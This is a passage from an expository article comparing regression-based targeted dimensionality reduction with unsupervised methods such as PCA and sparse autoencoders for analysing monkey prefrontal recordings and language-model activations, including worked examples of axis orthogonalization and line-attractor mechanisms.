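# Regression-based targeted dimensionality reduction versus unsupervised decomposition of population activity

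## Two ways to find structure in population activity

Neuroscientists can record hundreds or thousands of neurons at once while an animal performs a task. The neurons' firing rates at one moment, called the population activity, form a list of numbers too long to make sense of by eye. Two families of statistical methods reduce this list to a few quantities that researchers can plot and interpret.

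Supervised methods look for directions along which population activity varies with task variables, the quantities that the experimenter sets or records on each trial, such as the strength of a stimulus or the button the animal pressed. Targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR) is a supervised method that regresses each neuron's activity on the task variables and turns the coefficients into one direction per variable. Unsupervised decomposition breaks the activity into components by a statistical criterion, without using task variables. The researcher then works out what the components correspond to, if anything.

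People who study language models face nearly the same choice. As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers called activations, which play the same role as population activity. Researchers train either a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds a concept they have already labelled, or a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations into components without using labels.

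### The data matrix

Electrodes in the brain pick up spikes from nearby neurons. Software groups the spikes by waveform shape, assigns each group to a putative neuron, and smooths each neuron's spikes into a firing rate that changes over time. For $N$ neurons and $K$ trials of $T$ time points each, the rates form a $KT \times N$ matrix $X$, with one row per time point of each trial and one column per neuron.

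Each row is then a point in a space with $N$ dimensions, and successive rows trace a path through that space during the trial. An axis is a direction in the space, defined by one weight per neuron. The activity along an axis is the sum of the neurons' rates, each multiplied by that neuron's weight.

Many studies first average over all trials of the same condition. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, describe the result as an array of neurons by time by conditions. Averaging suppresses noise and lets researchers combine neurons that they never recorded together. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, used four datasets whose neurons came from many separate sessions, so the "population" they analyzed was partly constructed. Averaging also erases any differences between trials of the same condition.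 Williams and Linderman (2021), in *Statistical Neuroscience in the Single Trial Limit*, note that these can include fluctuating attention, changes of mind and changes of strategy.

When Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, decomposed the activity of 95 neurons from the sea slug *Aplysia*, longer time steps reduced the number of components needed to account for 80% or 90% of the variance. Choices like this affect both regression-based and unsupervised methods.

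### Mixed selectivity

Kobak and colleagues use recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys to show why single neurons are hard to interpret. The monkey feels two vibrations on its fingertip, three seconds apart, and presses one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. Many of the 832 recorded neurons change their firing with the frequency of the first vibration, with the decision, or with both. A single neuron's response to several task variables at once is called mixed selectivity, and it is typical in higher cortical areas.

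A made-up pair of neurons shows why this is awkward. Let $s$ be $+1$ for a strong stimulus and $-1$ for a weak one, and let $c$ be $+1$ for the right button and $-1$ for the left. Neuron A fires at $10+4s+4c$ spikes per second. Its rate is 10 both when a strong stimulus goes with a left press and when a weak stimulus goes with a right press, so the rate alone cannot separate the two situations. Neuron B fires at $10+4s-4c$ and has the same problem with the other two combinations. But the sum of the two rates is $20+8s$, which depends only on the stimulus, and the difference is $8c$, which depends only on the choice. Projecting the pair's activity onto two axes, with weights $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, therefore recovers both variables.

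The older approach was to select the neurons that pass a significance test for one variable and average their responses. Kobak and colleagues point out that this discards most of the variety that made the neurons puzzling.

Some mixing is also nonlinear. A neuron might fire only when a strong stimulus coincides with a right press, a response that no sum of a stimulus effect and a choice effect can reproduce. Researchers disagree about how much prefrontal cortex relies on such codes. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes two accounts, one in which neurons are tuned to what the task requires, so population activity has few dimensions, and another in which neurons mix variables nonlinearly, so activity spreads over many dimensions.

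### What each model knows and what it estimates

The supervised model treats activity as task variables times coefficients, plus noise:

$$X = SB + E$$

$S$ has one row per row of $X$ and one column per task variable, plus a column of ones for the baseline rate. $B$ has one row per column of $S$ and one column per neuron. The experimenter knows $X$ and $S$ and estimates $B$, and the noise $E$ is what remains. The row of $B$ for a task variable holds one weight per neuron, so it is already an axis.

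Neurons change what they respond to in the course of a trial, so researchers often fit the regression separately at each time point. In the notation of Bayones and colleagues, the rate of neuron $i$ is

$$r^i(t) = \beta_0^i(t) + \sum_k \beta_k^i(t)\,x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the value of task variable $k$. The coefficients now depend on time, and somebody has to decide at which moment to read off the axis.

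Given $S$, ordinary least squares has a unique solution, $\hat B = (S^\top S)^{-1}S^\top X$, as long as no column of $S$ is a linear combination of the others. Data from a well-trained animal can come close to violating this condition. If the stimulus determines the correct button and the animal almost always presses it, choice nearly duplicates stimulus, and it is hard to tell from the data which of the two a neuron follows.

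The unsupervised model has the same shape, with nothing known on the right-hand side:

$$X = ZV + E$$

Each column of $Z$ is the time course of one factor. $V$ has one row per factor and one column per neuron, and its entries, the loadings, measure how strongly each neuron takes part in each factor. The researcher supplies $X$, with each neuron's mean rate subtracted for simplicity, and a number of factors $d$, usually far smaller than $N$ for brain recordings, then estimates both $Z$ and $V$.

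### Why the unsupervised model has no unique answer

Take any solution $Z, V$ and any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $R$. Replace the factors by $ZR$ and the loadings by $R^{-1}V$. Then

$$(ZR)(R^{-1}V) = Z(RR^{-1})V = ZV$$

The fit is unchanged, but every factor may look different. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, conclude from this identity that factorization only makes sense with extra constraints or penalties. Williams and Linderman discuss this ambiguity, which is known as the "rotation problem" in principal component analysis and factor analysis.

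Neurons A and B illustrate this. With the mean rates removed, one solution has the factors $s$ and $c$, and both neurons load on both factors. Another has the factors $s+c$ and $s-c$. Neuron A is four times $s+c$ and neuron B is four times $s-c$, so each neuron loads on only one factor. Both solutions fit the recording with zero error, so it is equally consistent with neurons that combine separate factors for $s$ and $c$ and with neurons that each load on a single factor mixing the two.

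The regression model escapes only because the labels settle the matter. An experimenter who had coded the task as $s+c$ and $s-c$ would have got an equally good fit and different axes. In unsupervised decomposition a criterion has to do the job of the labels, and four are in common use:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) picks orthogonal axes in order of the variance they capture.
- Independent component analysis (ICA) picks factors that are as statistically independent of one another as possible.
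- Non-negative matrix factorization allows no negative values in the factors or the loadings, so components can only add.
- Sparse methods prefer factors that are at or near zero most of the time, typically through a penalty on the sum of their absolute values.

Unsupervised methods can disagree, even on two neurons. Suppose the four combinations of stimulus $s$ and button $c$ are equally frequent. PCA then cannot single out a pair of axes, because every perpendicular pair captures the same variance. ICA finds $s$ and $c$, which are independent, rather than $s+c$ and $s-c$, which are not, since whenever one of those is nonzero, the other is zero. A sparsity criterion favors $s+c$ and $s-c$, because each is zero in half of the combinations, while $s$ and $c$ are never zero. The recording alone cannot determine which answer is right, so choosing between them requires an assumption about the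 underlying signals.

Each criterion can also fail under some conditions. PCA reliably finds the subspace with the most variance, but its axes within that subspace depend on its requirement that they be orthogonal. Independence is not enough to identify Gaussian factors, because any rotation of them leaves the distribution of the data unchanged (*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, 2023). Requiring non-negativity helps because most rotations would make some values negative, but it is not always enough. Dorrell and colleagues study a network with non-negative activity that must reconstruct its input while keeping activity and weights small. Whether its best solution recovers the original sources depends on how widely the sources' joint values spread. If two sources enter the data along overlapping directions, the penalty on the weights can make the best solution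 mix sources that it would otherwise separate.

A decomposition can work much better when the assumption behind its criterion suits the system. Williams and Linderman describe a study of the salamander retina that factorized the visual stimuli preceding each spike of a ganglion cell, one of the retina's output neurons. The non-negative factors closely matched the receptive fields of the bipolar cells that feed the ganglion cell, which experimenters had located separately. PCA mixed those inputs together. Agreement with measurements made independently of the decomposition is about the best support an unsupervised component can have.

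A comparison on word vectors provides weaker evidence of the same kind. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that Murphy and colleagues compared a non-negative sparse decomposition with singular value decomposition, the matrix operation behind PCA. The two methods predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well, but when people judged whether the components made sense, precision rose from 46% to 92% with the sparse version. This is a reason not to treat how readable components are as a measure of how well they predict.

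Humphries distinguishes a weak principle, that dimension reduction is a convenient way to summarize a recording, from a strong one, that it reveals the signals the circuit actually computes with. The same result can support either view. In a recording of about 10,000 neurons from mouse visual cortex, 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance. The team that made the recording took this as evidence of a high-dimensional signal, and Humphries notes that 128 is also only about 1% of the possible dimensions.

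### Probes, sparse autoencoders and superposition

A linear probe is the supervised option for an artificial network. Researchers collect texts with a known label, say French or not French, record the activation vector $x$ for each, and fit a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ predicts the label. The vector $w$ is an axis in activation space. TDR works in the opposite direction, predicting the activity from the label. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places a successful probe near the bottom of a scale of claims about a concept, because it shows that the information is present and accessible but not whether the network uses it.

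A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the unsupervised option. It is a small network that turns $x$ into a long vector of non-negative latents $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

averaged over many activation vectors. The squared term punishes poor reconstruction, the sum punishes latents for being active, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Training usually holds the columns of $W_d$ at a fixed length, because otherwise the network could shrink $f$ and enlarge $W_d$ to dodge the penalty. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents. The columns of $W_d$ form the dictionary, one direction per latent. Apart from the offset, this is the factor model again,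 with $f$ in the role of $Z$ and the dictionary in the role of $V$, except that the factors now typically outnumber the dimensions of $x$. That makes the ambiguity worse. Even with the dictionary fixed, many different $f$ would rebuild the same $x$, so sparsity has to select the latent values as well as the directions.

The reason for so many latents is superposition, the linear encoding of more concepts than a layer has dimensions. "Linear" means that the activations for different concepts add. In an example from Klindt and colleagues, an image network's activations for an elephant and for a pink ball sum to approximately its activations for a picture of both. A layer with $m$ dimensions has only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so further concepts have to overlap with existing ones, and reading one concept picks up some of another. The overlap seldom does harm if few concepts are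 active at a time.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two concepts, each present independently with probability $p$, are encoded in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder with a ReLU decodes a positive $h$ as the first concept and a negative $h$ as the second, and errs only when both are present. It recovers a fraction $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each concept's variance, about 95% for $p = 0.05$. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half, however rare the concepts are. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a concept that the layer stores quite well.

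Mixed selectivity can occur without superposition, though the two are easy to confuse. Neurons A and B both respond to stimulus and choice, but nothing is in superposition because the stimulus and choice axes are perpendicular and there are only two variables for two neurons. Shi and colleagues make the same point with a 45° rotation, which turns two single-purpose neurons into two mixed ones without losing information. Rotating the coordinates changes the responses of single neurons but preserves the angles between concept directions.

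### Four questions for any result

We can compare results from brains and language models, whether or not the method used labels, by asking the same four questions about each. What labels or assumptions did the researcher supply, what structure did the method find, what did it miss, and what structure could it have reported even if the brain or network did not have it?

The two approaches give different results on the monkey recordings with the two vibrations. Kobak and colleagues gave TDR the frequency of the first vibration and the decision, and obtained one component for each. Together, these components explain only about 22% of the variance in firing rates. Their names are also misleading, because the stimulus component still carries decision-related activity and the decision component carries stimulus-related activity.

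PCA used only the firing rates and looked for the components that capture the most variance. Its first six components explain 69% of the variance, but the comparison with TDR is uneven because TDR has only two components and PCA maximizes the quantity being compared. The PCA components show strong changes over time that TDR left out, and several are related to the stimulus and the decision. However, PCA did not separate the variables, because its components can be as mixed as the neurons were. Bayones and colleagues stress that PCA forces its axes to be orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not evidence that the brain keeps its signals apart.

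## Colour or motion: regression axes in monkey prefrontal cortex

Targeted dimensionality reduction comes from an experiment on how monkeys ignore information irrelevant to a decision. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques, A and F, on a display of moving coloured dots. On each trial the dots had a net motion to the left or right and an excess of red or green. A cue at the point where the monkey fixed its gaze indicated whether to judge motion or colour. After 750 milliseconds of dots and a short delay, the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets.

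The strengths of the motion and the colour varied randomly from trial to trial, so the two often favoured different targets. When both monkeys had to judge motion, their choices depended strongly on the motion and only weakly on the colour, and the opposite held when they had to judge colour.

A popular explanation, early selection, is that visual areas filter out the irrelevant signal before it reaches prefrontal cortex. Another is that the signal arrives but has no effect because its axis does not overlap with the choice axis. This could happen if either the input axis or the choice axis rotates when the context changes. All of these explanations assume that an input drives the decision only to the extent that its axis overlaps with the choice axis. Testing them requires estimating the axes, which Mante and colleagues developed TDR to do.

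They recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-units, each of which pools the spikes of several neurons, in and around the frontal eye field, a part of prefrontal cortex that helps direct gaze. Most of these units came from separate sessions, so this population is partly constructed too. Single units responded to mixtures of choice, motion, colour and context. Some responded to only one variable, but they lay on a continuum with the rest.

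### From regression coefficients to axes

TDR starts with the time-by-time regression from the previous section, using four task variables: choice and context, each coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and the signed strengths of the motion and the colour. The fit uses correct and incorrect trials from both contexts. This keeps choice from duplicating motion, because in the colour context the same motion can precede either choice.

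The coefficients of all units for one variable $v$ form a vector $\beta_v(t)$. These vectors are noisy, so the next step is to denoise them with PCA. Mante and colleagues averaged the responses on correct trials within each condition, computed the principal components of the averages, and kept the first 12. If $u_1, \dots, u_{12}$ are the unit-length axes of those components, the denoised vector is

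$$\tilde\beta_v(t) = D\,\beta_v(t), \qquad D = \sum_{a=1}^{12} u_a u_a^\top$$

Multiplying by $D$ keeps the part of the coefficient vector that lies in the 12-dimensional subspace and deletes everything else.

The denoising step is an unsupervised decomposition. The labels determine which trials to average, but PCA then ranks directions by variance alone. If a task variable changes the activity only slightly, and in a direction that contributes little to the total variance, $D$ removes the change even though the regression had found it. Some of the 12 components may also capture activity that changes with time in the same way in every condition. TDR therefore finds the directions related to the labels only within the subspace that PCA has chosen.

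There is now one vector per variable per time point. TDR keeps the vector from the time when it is longest:

$$b_v = \tilde\beta_v(t_v^*), \qquad t_v^* = \arg\max_t \lVert \tilde\beta_v(t) \rVert$$

Each variable can have a different $t_v^*$. When an axis is estimated at a single moment, a signal that moved to a different set of units would look like a signal that faded. Mante and colleagues checked for this by re-estimating the motion, colour and context axes at each time point while the dots were on. These time-varying axes explained about as much variance as the fixed ones, with a similar time course.

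The four vectors usually overlap, so TDR replaces them with perpendicular axes by means of a QR decomposition:

$$[\,b_{\text{ch}}\;\; b_{\text{mo}}\;\; b_{\text{co}}\;\; b_{\text{cx}}\,] = QR$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular axes of length one, and $R$ is upper triangular, meaning that all its entries below the diagonal are zero. The last step is to project the average activity $\bar x_c(t)$ of each condition $c$ onto each axis $q_v$:

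$$p_{v,c}(t) = q_v^\top \bar x_c(t)$$

Plotting these projections against each other gives one path per condition through a space whose axes have names like "choice" and "motion".

### Orthogonalization depends on the order

Because $R$ is triangular, the first axis keeps the direction of its regression vector, and each later axis keeps only the part of its vector that is perpendicular to the earlier axes. In the 2013 analysis, the choice vector came before the motion vector.

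Suppose there are just two units, the choice vector is $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the motion vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$. Both have length one. Their overlap, the dot product, is $0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96$, so the two variables affect the units in nearly the same way. The choice axis stays at $(0.8, 0.6)$. To get the motion axis, subtract the overlapping part from the motion vector:

$$(0.6, 0.8) - 0.96\,(0.8, 0.6) = (-0.168,\; 0.224)$$

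This remainder has length 0.28. Dividing by 0.28 gives the motion axis $(-0.6, 0.8)$.

Although the motion vector has positive weights on both units, the motion axis has a negative weight on the first. A motion response of size one shows up as only 0.28 on the motion axis, or about 8% of its variance, and as 0.96 on the choice axis. A reader of the plot could easily conclude that motion affects the population only weakly, when its effect is as large as that of choice.

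If the motion vector comes first instead, the motion axis is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the choice axis becomes $(0.8, -0.6)$. Now choice looks weak. The data and the plane that the two axes span are the same in both cases.

With choice first, the motion axis is free of choice, since $(0.8, 0.6)\cdot(-0.6, 0.8) = 0$, but the choice axis still contains a large motion component. In general, each axis excludes the regression vectors of the variables before it in the order but can pick up those that come after. With hundreds of units, a short remainder is also sensitive to noise. Dividing by 0.28 makes errors in the remainder about 3.6 times as large.

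In monkey F, the coefficients for colour and choice were strongly correlated across units, and the colour axis that remained after orthogonalization explained only a small fraction of the variance. Mante and colleagues reported the correlation and did not draw a firm conclusion about colour in that monkey.

### Irrelevant motion reaches prefrontal cortex

While the dots were on, activity moved gradually along the choice axis, in opposite directions for the two choices, as one would expect if the population were adding up evidence for one target or the other. It also moved away from the choice axis along the axis of the relevant stimulus, further for stronger stimuli and in opposite directions for evidence favouring opposite targets. By the time the dots disappeared, activity had returned close to the choice axis, but its displacement along that axis remained.

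The most surprising result is that motion moved the activity along the motion axis by a comparable amount whether or not the monkey had to judge motion. In monkey A, the same was true of colour. The irrelevant signal was somewhat weaker, but not by enough to explain the behaviour. Strong irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the monkey's choices, even though it moved the activity further than relevant motion of intermediate strength, which had a large effect.

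Context had its own axis, along which the paths for the two tasks were well separated, but context hardly changed the directions of the other axes. When Mante and colleagues estimated the axes separately for each context, the two sets spanned largely overlapping subspaces. This counts against the explanations in which the input axis or the choice axis changes direction between contexts.

Some of this picture follows from the method. The QR decomposition makes the axes perpendicular, and activity along the motion axis is ordered by motion strength partly because a regression on motion strength produced the axis. The coefficients before orthogonalization are better evidence that choice and motion are distinct, because they formed clearly different patterns across the units. Mante and colleagues also split the trials in half, repeated the analysis on each half, and found similar patterns. Paths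 from one half explained on average 94% of the variance in paths from the other.

The comparison between contexts is even more informative, because the regression doesn't force irrelevant motion to produce a large response. If a filter had removed motion in the colour context, the paths for different motion strengths would have overlapped. Mante and colleagues confirmed this by simulating populations for each of the rejected explanations and running TDR on them. The resulting plots differed from each other and from the recordings. Early selection therefore looks wrong for motion in both monkeys and for colour in monkey A. In monkey F, the colour signal looked much like a choice signal, as expected under early selection, though a weak trace also appeared on the colour axis in both contexts.

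### A mechanism inferred from a trained network

TDR shows that the irrelevant signal is present, but not how the circuit keeps it from affecting the decision. To find a candidate mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial recurrent network, in which units feed back onto each other, on a version of the task. The network received noisy motion and colour inputs plus a context signal, and had to produce $+1$ or $-1$ at the end. Training specified only the correct output, not how the network should compute it.

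Activity in the trained network had the same main features as the recordings, but its motion and colour signals lasted as long as the input did, whereas the monkeys' signals faded before the dots disappeared.

The network's advantage is that all its connections are known. Mante and colleagues searched for fixed points, patterns of activity that do not change without sensory input. In each context, the fixed points formed a line attractor, an approximate line along the choice axis to which activity quickly returns when pushed off. Activity stays where it is on the line, so its position there can store the evidence collected so far.

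Near a fixed point the network behaves approximately like a linear system. Let $\rho$ be the direction of the line and let $u$ be the displacement caused by a brief pulse of input. Once the activity has returned to the line, its net displacement is

$$\Delta = \rho\,(\lambda^\top u), \qquad \lambda^\top\rho = 1$$

Mante and colleagues call $\lambda$ the selection vector. The vectors $\rho$ and $\lambda$ are the right and left eigenvectors of the linear system for the eigenvalue near zero. The mechanism works because they can point in different directions.

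For example, suppose the line runs along $\rho = (1, 0)$ and a motion pulse displaces the activity by $u = (0.5, 1)$ in both contexts. If the selection vector is $(1, 0.5)$ when motion is relevant, then $\lambda^\top u = 1$ and the activity ends up one unit along the line. If the selection vector is $(1, -0.5)$ when colour is relevant, then $\lambda^\top u = 0$ and the activity returns to where it started. The pulse initially moves the activity 0.5 along the line in both contexts, but the activity's return to the line doubles this movement when motion is relevant and cancels it when colour is relevant.

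This contradicts the assumption behind the earlier explanations, because the overlap between the input and the choice axis is the same in both contexts and does not determine whether the input affects the choice. The trained network behaved this way. Its inputs overlapped substantially with the line attractor, and the selection vector turned with context so that it was perpendicular to whichever input was irrelevant.

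The network also allowed TDR's regression vectors to be compared with the true input directions, which are given by the input weights. The match was close when the input was irrelevant. When motion was relevant, however, the motion vector had a large component along the choice axis, because the network was accumulating motion evidence there and regression did not separate the input from its consequences. Orthogonalization removes that component, but it also removes the part of the true input that lies along the choice axis. The true motion input lay mostly in the plane spanned by the choice and motion axes, rather than along the motion axis itself.

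In the network, the motion vectors from the two contexts pointed in different directions but lay in the same plane as the choice vector. The monkeys' regression vectors could therefore also turn between contexts while the subspaces containing them largely overlapped, so this overlap is weaker evidence than a direct match between individual axes would be.

The recordings support the conclusions that irrelevant motion reaches this part of prefrontal cortex, that its pattern differs from the pattern for choice, and that its strength differs too little between contexts to explain the behaviour. The line attractor and the selection vector are inferences from a network that solves the same task and produces similar plots. Mante and colleagues did not measure a selection vector in the monkeys, and TDR could not have found one, because $\lambda$ describes how activity evolves and is not a direction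 associated with any task variable. Later analyses complicate the account. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found several dimensions per variable. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted the responses equally well with a mechanism based on subtle changes to the inputs.

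### Fitting the axes together

The dependence on order is a defect of sequential orthogonalization, and later methods avoid it. Demixed PCA is a related method that also uses labels. A closer relative is optimal TDR, which Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, introduced. It makes perpendicularity a constraint on the fit instead of imposing it afterwards. In outline, with $x_{v,c}$ for the value of variable $v$ in condition $c$ and the mean rates subtracted, the problem is

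$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_K}\; \sum_{c,t}\Big\lVert \bar x_c(t) - \sum_v b_v\,x_{v,c} \Big\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad b_v^\top b_w = 0 \;\text{ for } v \neq w$$

where $t$ runs over the chosen period of the trial. Since the fit adjusts all the vectors together, no variable has priority.

In the two-unit example, if choice and motion are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best perpendicular axes for the vectors $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ are $(1, 0)$ for choice and $(0, 1)$ for motion. Each axis keeps 0.8 of its own variable's response, whereas the sequential method keeps 1 for choice and 0.28 for motion. But each axis also picks up 0.6 of the other variable's response, so joint fitting splits the overlap evenly without removing it. If two variables affect the population in similar ways, no pair of perpendicular axes can represent both faithfully.

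Kimmel and colleagues applied the method to 68 units from one monkey and 342 from another, recorded in orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in judging value. The monkeys saw an offer of zero to eight drops of juice and could accept it by holding their gaze still for several seconds or reject it by looking away. The three variables were offer size, choice, and expected reward, which is the product of the first two.

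These variables are correlated, since monkeys accept large offers more often, so it helps to consider them together. For example, one unit fired more on rejected trials later in the trial. Because the monkeys rejected small offers more often, this made the unit's preference for offer size appear to reverse.

Kimmel and colleagues decided beforehand when they expected each variable to matter, and estimated its axis from that period rather than taking each vector at its longest. They used the first half second for the offer axis and the waiting period that followed for the other two. They used perpendicular axes only to read out activity over time. To measure how similar two representations were, they used the unconstrained regression vectors, because the correlation between perpendicular axes is zero regardless of the neural activity.

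The unconstrained vectors were at most modestly correlated. Noise could also produce a low correlation, so Kimmel and colleagues calculated how correlated two identical representations would appear with the same amount of noise. The observed correlations were significantly closer to zero. The representations were also more selective and more stable than expected from the dimensionality and smoothness of the activity alone. These tests set a stricter standard than the 2013 study did, which makes the claim of separate axes more convincing.

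### Colour and response axes across three tasks

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, used TDR in a newer experiment on task switching. Two monkeys saw objects that varied in colour between red and green and in shape between a "bunny" and a "tee". In one task they judged shape and answered by looking to the upper left or lower right. In another they judged colour and answered along the other diagonal. In the third they judged colour but answered along the first diagonal. No cue signalled the current task, so the monkeys had to work it out from their rewards.

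The regression model for single neurons had more terms than the 2013 model. It included colour category, shape category, task, response direction, reward, and time elapsed in the session, with a penalty to limit overfitting. Tafazoli and colleagues then used TDR to project population activity from lateral prefrontal cortex onto an axis for colour category and one axis for each pair of targets. In both colour tasks, the activity moved first along the colour axis and then along the response axis that the current task required.

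Tafazoli and colleagues used TDR mainly to visualize this sequence and based their main claims on classifiers. They trained a classifier to read colour from 480 prefrontal neurons during one colour task and tested it on the other. It performed above chance whichever task it was trained on. A response classifier also worked across the two tasks that shared targets. A direction that predicts a label in a new task is harder to dismiss as a by-product of the fit than one plotted only with the data used to find it.

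The transfer test for colour has a possible confound. In both colour tasks, the monkeys had to look right for red (upper right in one task, lower right in the other) and left for green, so a classifier could have used the horizontal direction of the coming eye movement instead of colour. The timing makes this less likely. Colour could be decoded across tasks about 65 milliseconds after the object appeared, but the shared response signal only after about 128 milliseconds. Tafazoli and colleagues also ran separate controls for movement. On individual trials, the strength of the colour signal predicted the later signal on the response axis in use, but not on the other response axis.

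Their monkeys seem to have handled irrelevant information differently from those in the 2013 experiment. Information about colour or shape was weaker in prefrontal cortex when the other feature was relevant. As the monkeys learned that they should now judge colour, the separation between red and green grew while the shape signal shrank. The two experiments used different training and tasks, and classifier accuracy is not the same measure as distance along a TDR axis, so the results do not directly contradict each other. They do suggest that the nearly full-strength irrelevant signal seen in the dots task does not occur in prefrontal cortex in every task.

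## The same recordings with fewer assumptions

Later analyses of the colour-and-motion recordings dropped TDR's assumption that each variable has a single fixed axis, and some also modelled how the activity evolves. They found that TDR had missed some signals and that more than one mechanism fits the recordings.

### Several dimensions per variable

Aoi and Pillow, in *Model-based targeted dimensionality reduction for neuronal population data*, proposed a version of TDR in 2018 that estimates how many axes each variable needs. It starts from the same time-by-time regression. For each variable $p$, the coefficients of all units at all time points form a matrix $B_p$, with one row per unit and one column per time point. Model-based TDR adds the restriction that each coefficient matrix is a product of two thin matrices:

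$$B_p = W_p G_p$$

Each of the $r_p$ columns of $W_p$ is an axis, with one entry per unit. Each of the $r_p$ rows of $G_p$ is the time course of the response along the corresponding axis. The number $r_p$ is the rank of $B_p$. If $r_p = 1$, the variable always affects the units in the same pattern and only the strength of that pattern changes over time, which is the assumption behind using a single fixed axis.

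Suppose two units respond to strong rightward motion with $(1, 0)$ early in the trial, $(0.7, 0.7)$ in the middle and $(0, 0.9)$ late. The length of the response barely changes, from 1 to 0.99 to 0.9. TDR takes its axis from the moment when the response is longest, so the axis is $(1, 0)$, and the response along it falls from 1 to 0.7 to 0. The coefficient matrix for these three moments has rank two, so a model with $r_p = 2$ captures the whole response.

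The ranks have to come from somewhere. Trying every combination would be hopeless, since six variables and 15 time points allow $15^6$ of them, more than 11 million. Aoi and Pillow use a greedy search guided by the Akaike information criterion,

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2m - 2\log L$$

where $m$ is the number of fitted parameters and $L$ is the likelihood of the data under the model. A lower value is better, so an extra dimension has to improve the fit by enough to pay for its parameters. The search starts with one dimension per variable. At each step it tries adding a dimension to each variable in turn, keeps the addition that lowers the AIC most, and stops when no addition lowers it.

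In simulations with 100 neurons and known ranks between one and six, this procedure usually found the correct rank even with 50 trials, when each neuron had data from only about 20 of them. When it was wrong, it mostly underestimated the rank. The test was favourable because the simulated responses were linear, as the model assumes, but replacing the Gaussian noise with more realistic spike counts made almost no difference.

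Aoi and colleagues then applied the method to 762 units from monkey A and 640 from monkey F. They kept the four variables of the 2013 analysis and added the absolute strengths of motion and colour, because some units responded more strongly to evidence for one target than for the other. They also included a term for activity that changed with time in the same way on every trial. They fitted the model without requiring the subspaces of different variables to be perpendicular, and orthogonalized them only for plotting.

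Every variable needed at least two dimensions in monkey F and at least three in monkey A. The lower numbers in monkey F may be partly due to its smaller dataset.

The additional dimensions change the account of the stimulus signals. Along the TDR axes, motion and colour signals decayed while the dots were still on the screen. In the larger subspaces, activity first moved outward along one direction and then turned into others, so information about the stimulus persisted throughout the period that Aoi and colleagues analyzed. They checked this on held-out trials. Projections onto the larger subspaces were also larger than those onto the TDR axes, but this is less informative because several axes can easily capture more activity than one.

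The 2013 study looked for moving signals by re-estimating its axes at each time point and found little sign of them. Noise may explain the difference, because each of those estimates used data from only one time point, whereas the low-rank model pools all time points and can therefore detect weaker late responses.

### Ordering the axes by time

The labels determine a subspace for each variable but not the axes within it, so each subspace has the same rotation problem as unsupervised decomposition. Aoi and colleagues resolved this with sequential PCA, an unsupervised method that orders axes by when activity starts to move along them.

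The method takes the paths from the start of the period up to time $t$ and computes how much of their variance a single direction can explain. This share rises or stays high while the paths run straight and falls when they turn. The method places a transition at the peak, takes the direction that explains the most variance up to that point as the first axis, subtracts the activity along it, and repeats the process on what remains.

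For example, take a path from the origin through $(1,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(2,1)$. One direction explains all of the variance up to $(2,0)$, but only about 95% once $(2,1)$ is included. Sequential PCA therefore gives $(1,0)$ as the first axis and $(0,1)$ as the second. Ordinary PCA without centring fits all three points at once and tilts its first axis by about 13 degrees, which mixes the initial movement with the later turn. The peak is harder to locate in noisy data, and Aoi and colleagues had to smooth the paths first.

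Sequential PCA of the recordings produced "early", "middle" and "late" axes. The early stimulus axes resembled the TDR axes and carried a similarly brief signal, and the middle and late axes carried the information that TDR had lost. A path can use two dimensions without rotating, so Aoi and colleagues also measured the angle the paths turned through and compared it with the angle in random data with the same means and covariances. They found rotation for motion, colour, choice and context, though it was less consistent for colour in monkey F.

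It isn't clear what the later dimensions are for. In monkey A, population activity predicted the choice with better than 95% accuracy within 300 to 350 milliseconds of the dots appearing, about when the paths began to turn. Decoding from the early axis alone was nearly as accurate as decoding from the full choice subspace. Aoi and colleagues suggest that the turn may mark the monkey's commitment to a decision, or the start of preparation for the eye movement. The two are hard to separate in these recordings because each choice was also a planned eye movement.

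### A linear dynamical model

Model-based TDR describes where activity goes but contains no rule that produces the movement. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted such a rule directly to the average responses on correct trials:

$$x(t) = A\,x(t-1) + B_m u_m(t) + B_c u_c(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t) + d$$

Here $x(t)$ is a latent state with far fewer dimensions than the number of units. The matrix $A$ describes how the circuit transforms its own activity from one 50-millisecond step to the next. The vectors $u_m$ and $u_c$ are external motion and colour inputs that enter along the directions in $B_m$ and $B_c$. The matrix $C$ and the constant vector $d$ map the latent state to the firing of the recorded units.

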